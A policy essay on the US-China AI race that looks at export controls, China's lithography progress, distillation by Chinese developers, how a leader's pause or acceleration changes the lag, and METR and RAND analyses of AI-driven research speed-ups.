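*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin, July 2026) reported that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun producing China's first immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC uses for its best chips. The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Its machines still need testing and don't come close to ASML's current ones. ASML began selling immersion DUV machines in the mid-2000s, so China is about two decades behind, although it could buy ASML's for most of that time and had little need to build its own.

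China also has a prototype EUV machine. A team that included former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation that December. TrendForce (2025) reports that the team used parts from older ASML machines, and that the prototype could generate EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that ASML's chief executive had said earlier in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to get this far.

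A prototype doesn't guarantee a production machine within a few years. ASML spent nearly two decades perfecting EUV before it entered commercial use in 2019, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. If China succeeded in 2030, it would be 11 years behind ASML. Epoch AI, writing in 2026, expects China to take longer.

### Did the restrictions speed China up?

The restrictions made China try harder. Asia Times describes thousands of engineers working on the EUV project in a Huawei-coordinated network of companies and institutes. Aishengna's owners set it up with about $1 billion in August 2023, ten months after the major American controls. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Beijing's main programmes for making its own chips began before the controls. But a country can try harder and still catch up later than it would have without restrictions, as the Soviet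 Union may have done. Whether the controls backfired depends on what China would have achieved without them, and the answer differs for chips and for chipmaking machines.

The export controls have probably delayed China's chipmaking. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but ASML never delivered it. If SMIC had had EUV and stayed three years behind TSMC, as it was at 7 nanometres, it would have made 5-nanometre chips in 2023. If its best process of 2026 counts as equivalent to 5 nanometres, the controls delayed it by about three years. If only its next process does, which Huawei will probably first use in AI chips in late 2028, the delay is about five years. The delay could be shorter, because SMIC might have failed to reach 5 nanometres even with EUV. GlobalFoundries in the United States and UMC in Taiwan could buy any equipment they wanted, but both stopped developing leading-edge processes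 around 2018 because it cost too much.

Export controls have probably backfired for lithography machines, in that China will get its own EUV machine sooner than it would have without them. If Chinese chip factories could buy ASML's proven machines, few would risk buying a Chinese one, and Chinese toolmakers would have little revenue or practice. But the controls leave China better off in chips only once its own machines outperform the ones it could have bought, and on Epoch AI's projections that won't happen before 2030.

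A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers it would otherwise lose to Nvidia. Nvidia said its share of the Chinese market for AI chips had dropped to zero, and Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from its AI chips in 2026. Epoch AI adds that Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips will find faults in the software, which helps Huawei fix them. But Huawei can only meet this demand if it has enough memory and good factories, which controls on chipmaking equipment limit. Jensen Huang's argument that controls help Chinese chipmakers is therefore stronger against a chip ban alone than against a ban on both chips and equipment.

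Few of the experts who argue about whether the controls slowed China compare its progress with what it would have been without them. Heim says the controls "substantially slowed" China, and he and the Council on Foreign Relations mainly point to how far Chinese chips are behind American ones. Huang points to how close they are, and has said that China is "right behind us", according to Blablová and Rahman in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Blablová and Rahman agree that Chinese hardware has been gaining on several measures, but note that China's top developers still mainly use Nvidia chips. China could be gaining because of the controls or in spite of them, so neither comparison settles whether they slowed it.

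Soviet history gives Huang's argument little support. The West restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades, and the Soviet chip industry never caught up. The experts at the CIA's conference thought that relying less on Western technology would put even the Soviets' modest goals at risk. Still, Miller thinks people overstate how much Western controls slowed the Soviet Union, but he considers controls on China very powerful. Flamm wonders what changed. One plausible answer is that several companies in the United States and Japan sold good lithography machines in the 1980s, whereas only ASML sells EUV machines today.

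### Does complexity make copying harder?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018) that weapons have become so complex that imitating them is much harder than it was a century ago. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of parts that have to work together. The know-how to build it is spread among thousands of people, so a country that steals the plans may still lack most of what it needs.

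Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare Germany's attempt to match British battleships before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. China had more foreign investment, more trade and better opportunities for spying, which should have made imitation easier. But Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent over $20 billion on them in a decade, and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. An impurity in a turbine blade or the wrong water for rinsing a weld can cause a disaster.

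Political scientists objected that a determined country will manage to catch up. The Gillis replied that some production skills take years of practice no matter how much a government wants them, and that the Soviet approach that had worked before 1950 was failing by the 1970s. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley argued instead that HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that Germany set out to match, mostly rearranged existing technology, and that the United States and Japan had thought of the design first. Many industrial countries could also build cruise missiles and even nuclear weapons, so the decision to build these weapons matters more than the difficulty of building them. Farley adds that the Gillis leave out export controls and the legal arms trade. If controls also slowed China down, complexity explains less of its delay.

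Chips are among the most complex products, and the Soviet failure to catch up fits the Gillis' argument well. But South Korea and Taiwan mastered chipmaking within a few decades. So complexity seems to prevent followers from catching up when they have to rely on copying, while those who can also buy machines, hire experienced people and sell to demanding customers can still do it.

### Why chips take years and AI models take months

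An AI developer resembles Farley's battleship builders more than it resembles SMIC. It combines known methods with chips made by others, and it can rent the chips if it can't buy them. A Chinese chipmaker can't rent an EUV machine, so it has to replace ASML, which itself depends on specialist suppliers of mirrors and lasers.

Competitors can also learn more from a finished model than from a finished chip. Chinese developers can train on an American model's answers, but an engineer who takes a chip apart sees the pattern and learns little about the temperatures, chemicals and machine settings that produced it. In 1986, the experts at the CIA's conference already considered dense chips hard to copy this way. Chip engineers also take longer to test ideas, since they may wait months for a wafer, while an AI researcher can try an idea on a small model in days.

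Finally, better algorithms let AI developers do more with the chips they have. Suppose Chinese developers had a hundredth of the compute of American ones, roughly the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If efficiency and compute each tripled every year on both sides, then by the lag formula, Chinese models would be about two years behind, even though Chinese chips were three to four years behind.

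## What happens to the lag when the leader slows down or speeds up

The lag formula uses fixed growth rates for each side, so the follower advances at its own speed whatever the leader does. Most people who worry about losing lead by slowing down assume the same. If they are right, each month that American developers stop shortens their lead over Chinese developers by a month, and each year that they work 10% more slowly shortens it by 1.2 months. Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead also depends on this assumption.

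Even on this assumption, mild rules shorten the lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, and calls the effect of safety rules "so small that even the sign is uncertain". Rules that slowed American developers by 5% would take 20 years to reduce the lead by one year. A long stop could reduce it far more, by an amount that depends on whether the follower needs the leader in order to advance.

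### How much the follower draws from the leader

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. This adds the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation to a lag of about seven months between public releases. The estimate's author would add about two months to the lag to account for models that American companies keep for internal use, and suspects that drafting as a whole shortens the lag by somewhat more than 6.5 months.

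These figures are slightly inconsistent. If the true lag is nine months and drafting saves China at least 6.5 months, China would be at least 15.5 months behind without it, which is more than the 13 months IFP expects from America's extra compute alone. If 13 months is right and the true lag is nine, drafting saves only four months. So drafting could plausibly save anywhere from four months to seven or more.

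tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They want American companies to slow down together even without an agreement with China, so they need to know whether China would catch up in the meantime. They divide the sources of Chinese capability into two groups:

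- home-grown: domestic compute, talent and data;
- American-derived: smuggled chips, distillation, practice problems bought for reinforcement learning, espionage, returning researchers, and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models.

They pay most attention to distillation, because it plausibly matters a lot and is comparatively easy to stop.

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would be deprived only of new American models to copy and new methods to learn about. Smugglers could still move chips, and Chinese engineers could still use existing American models to write code. To stop that, the United States would need controls on chips and on access to models, which it could also impose without slowing down.

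### Limits on the leader's compute and methods

In the first of ChinaTalk's two scenarios, a cap on American developers' compute or on their use of AI to automate research greatly reduces their lead but doesn't eliminate it. By IFP's figures, each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, so American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about a quarter of the 13-month lead. To lose all of it, they would have to give up about fifteen sixteenths of their compute.

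A cap reduces the lead more over time than a single cut does, because China's compute keeps growing. Suppose American compute stays at today's level while China's grows 1.9 times a year, the rate IFP expected before the November rule. The lead from compute falls by about three months a year, from 13 months to 10 after one year and 7 after two, and disappears after a little over four years. If drafting always recovers half of that lead, the measured lag starts at 6.5 months and shrinks by about 1.5 months a year.

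Some of IFP's own researchers would prefer a narrower policy. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. Companies that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm. Their version should shrink the lead less than a general cap would, unless automated research turns out to drive progress in everything else.

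### Longer delays before release

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American developers keep building at full speed but test each model longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before.

The size of the effect depends on how much the follower relies on released models. Suppose the leader used to release its models at once, and a follower matched each one seven months later. The leader now holds every model back for six months. If half of the follower's progress depends on released models, the delay sets it back by three months:

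| Share of the follower's progress that depends on released models | True lag | Lag between releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 1 month |
| Half | 10 months | 4 months |
| All | 13 months | 7 months |

In the middle case, the American lead grows by three months, even though the lag between releases falls from seven months to four, which makes China seem to be catching up fast. Most researchers count from public releases, so they could easily mistake a policy of longer testing for a loss of the lead.

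ChinaTalk notes that a government could combine release delays with limits on inputs. In the middle case, a six-month delay lengthens the true lag by almost as much as halving American compute shortens it. The companies would lose some revenue during the delay, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

### A leader that stops for a year

A complete stop is a harsher test than either of these scenarios. Suppose a follower is seven months behind when the leader stops improving its models for 12 months. Distances are in months of the leader's normal progress, and "full speed" means the leader's normal speed.

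| The follower's speed | When it draws level | Where it stands after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed throughout | Month 7 | 5 months ahead |
| Half speed throughout | Month 14, if the stop lasts that long | 1 month behind |
| Full speed while there is something to copy, then none | Month 7 | Level |

If the leader stops for a year when the lag is seven months, it stays ahead only if the follower averages less than 58% of its normal speed. If the true lag is nine months, the follower has to average 75% to catch up. The two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased models therefore make a big difference to how long the leader can stop without losing its lead.

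ChinaTalk's figures suggest one reason a follower might stall just after catching up. The follower can match the leader in month 7 because copying reduces the compute it needs. Without copying, it would take until month 13 or 14. Until then, it may not have enough compute to go beyond what it has copied. If so, the leader could stop for more than a year before the follower overtook it.

That is probably too optimistic for the leader. A Chinese developer that has matched the best American model can use its own model to write code, grade attempts and prepare data for a successor. It would make some progress after month 7, though it would have to pay for its own failed experiments because nobody ahead would be showing what works.

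### Reasons to expect the follower to keep going

The half-speed case assumes that the follower slows down as soon as the leader stops. But the follower would still have seven months of progress to copy, because it hasn't yet matched the models already on sale. If it went at full speed until month 7 and then at half speed, it would finish the year 2.5 months ahead of the leader, not one month behind. If the leader stopped for less than seven months, the follower might hardly slow down at all. Amodei's simple subtraction would then be about right for short stops, and drafting would matter mainly for long ones.

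The follower also keeps the outputs it has collected, and it can buy more. ChinaTalk describes Chinese resellers who provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and says some of these resellers sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. It also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly, so old outputs can still be useful even if the leader hides its model's reasoning.

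Chinese developers also have their own talent and ideas. AI Under Heaven describes them as the world leaders in research on making models more efficient. One example is DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs as it runs. According to VOA, Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, and it denies that distillation was responsible. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford University writes that Chinese models "are not excellent only because of distillation".

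These examples show that some of China's progress is home-grown, but they don't show how fast China would move alone. AI Under Heaven adds that most of the innovations go into products that imitate American ones. According to Hindustan Times, Zhang Yiming acknowledged that his ban on distilling other companies' models was making ByteDance fall behind. ByteDance can still read everyone's papers, so this suggests that distillation matters even to a strong follower, though nobody has published how far behind it fell.

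A slowdown might also give China a reason to invest more. If the American companies stood still, a Chinese developer could hope to have the best model in the world, not just a cheaper version of an older American one. Investors and officials who wouldn't fund a developer that always stayed second might fund that. But a shortage of chips limits Chinese developers more than a lack of ambition does, and chip factories take years to build. Some of this investment is already under way. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). More money would probably help China more in a slowdown of several years than in a one-year stop.

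Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat. The skier may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. On this view, American companies might regret cutting off China's access, because China would then have to find its own way to the front. An American slowdown that preserves access gives China less reason to do so.

The weakest part of all these calculations is the split. IFP's 6.5 months and Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation both measure distance, but the effect of a slowdown depends on speed. A follower could be 13 months behind without drafting and still move as fast as the leader. ChinaTalk also warns that the answer depends on when one asks. The American defences against distillation could provide better evidence in 2027 if they cut the flow of data by 90% or more. But the rule on rented compute took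 effect at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which one slowed China down.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up the leader

Amodei's company, Anthropic, was speeding up while he was calling for a slower pace. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true factor could be between 1.3 and 3.

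The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a 1.9-fold increase since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models.

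METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which researchers at Anthropic use mainly as an assistant. If that's right, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. A ban on using AI in research would then cut its present speed by more than a third, making the ban one of the more powerful limits in ChinaTalk's first scenario.

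The tests behind these numbers cover tasks with answers that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement on real work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. In informal polls, employees put their own productivity at up to 12 times what it would be without AI, but METR considers this very weak evidence. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about that.

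Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up could give others a roadmap. So Anthropic believes a follower could still learn something valuable. Fist and colleagues think general technical measures are probably already well understood in both countries, and that only information about the latest breakthroughs needs this kind of protection.

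The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building their own successors), thezvi points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. The Indian Express reports that one of them finished training in July, and it was still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November. That is a gap of more than three months, compared with the two that ChinaTalk allows for. At twice the old pace, three months of extra work on models produces as much progress as six months did before.

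There is less evidence about the other leading companies. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, but no outsider has published a comparable study of its pace.

### The same lag, a larger gap

If the leader doubles its speed and the follower copies well enough to stay seven months behind, the gap in capability doubles. At 14.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a seven-month lag corresponds to about 8 points. At twice that pace, it corresponds to almost 17 points, roughly the distance between GPT-4 and o1, even though the lag in months has not changed.

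If the follower stays at its old speed instead, the two measures of the lead diverge. After a year, the leader has gained 28.6 points and the follower 14.3, so the gap has grown from about 8 points to almost 23. The leader passed the follower's current level nine and a half months ago, which means the backward-looking gap has grown by a third. The follower needs another 19 months to reach the leader's current level, so the forward-looking gap has nearly tripled.

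*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), examines whether such a gap keeps growing. It models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as one that these feedbacks keep widening, so that the follower is less and less able to compete.

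A simplified version with only one gap shows why there is a threshold. Suppose the lead itself lets the leader widen the gap by 30% a year, while copying closes 40%. A gap of 10 points then shrinks to 9 after a year and about 8 after two. If AI research doubles the widening effect to 60%, the same gap grows by 20% a year and reaches 62 points after ten years. Restrictions that cut the copying from 40% to 20% would also make the gap grow, but by only 10% a year.

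Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over a wide range of assumptions. In some, the follower catches up, and in others, even a modest lead grows into dominance. Self-improving AI is enough to produce dominance, but experience from wide use or reinvested profits can also produce it. The follower can do much more to counter the lead while the gap is small. It can sometimes delay or prevent a lead that comes from use and investment, but a lead that comes from self-improving AI is generally hard to reverse once established.

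The model can't give the real-world odds of either outcome. It assumes that AGI can completely replace human workers, works reliably and stays under control. METR's findings fit the early part of a self-reinforcing lead, but they also fit a single speed-up that other companies will soon share. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

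### A follower can inherit the gains

A lead that comes from better models is vulnerable if a follower gets the latest one. Suppose the leader uses its sixth model to build its seventh, and its seventh to build its eighth. A follower that gets the eighth can use it to build a ninth without paying to develop the sixth or seventh. It benefits from all the automated research that led to the eighth, however fast that research was.

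The leader can reduce this risk by using its best models only internally and selling weaker or narrower ones. It can also limit how much outsiders use a model, or refuse to help them with AI research. These measures wouldn't help if someone stole the weights. Distillation passes on much less than theft does. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese companies think self-improving AI may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have.

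Even a follower that stole the leader's weights would have fewer chips to run them on. With 16 times as much compute, the leader could run 16 times as many automated researchers. The AI Futures Project estimates that a thousand times as many researchers would speed up research 25-fold. If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, 16 times as many would speed it up about 3.6-fold. In that case, theft would close the gap at first, but a year later the follower would be more than eight months behind again. Theft also wouldn't give the follower the profits and data centres behind the other feedbacks in Sytsma's model.

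The forward-looking gap determines how long the leader can stop before the follower catches up. Qian lists self-improving AI among the proposed ways to widen the American lead and make slowing down safer. If China didn't speed up, a year at double pace would let American developers stop for 19 months before China caught up, instead of seven. But they would first have to go through the stage of automated research that many supporters of pacing want to slow down. And if China had kept up during that year by copying, it would need only seven months to close the gap at the doubled pace, or 14 at its old pace.
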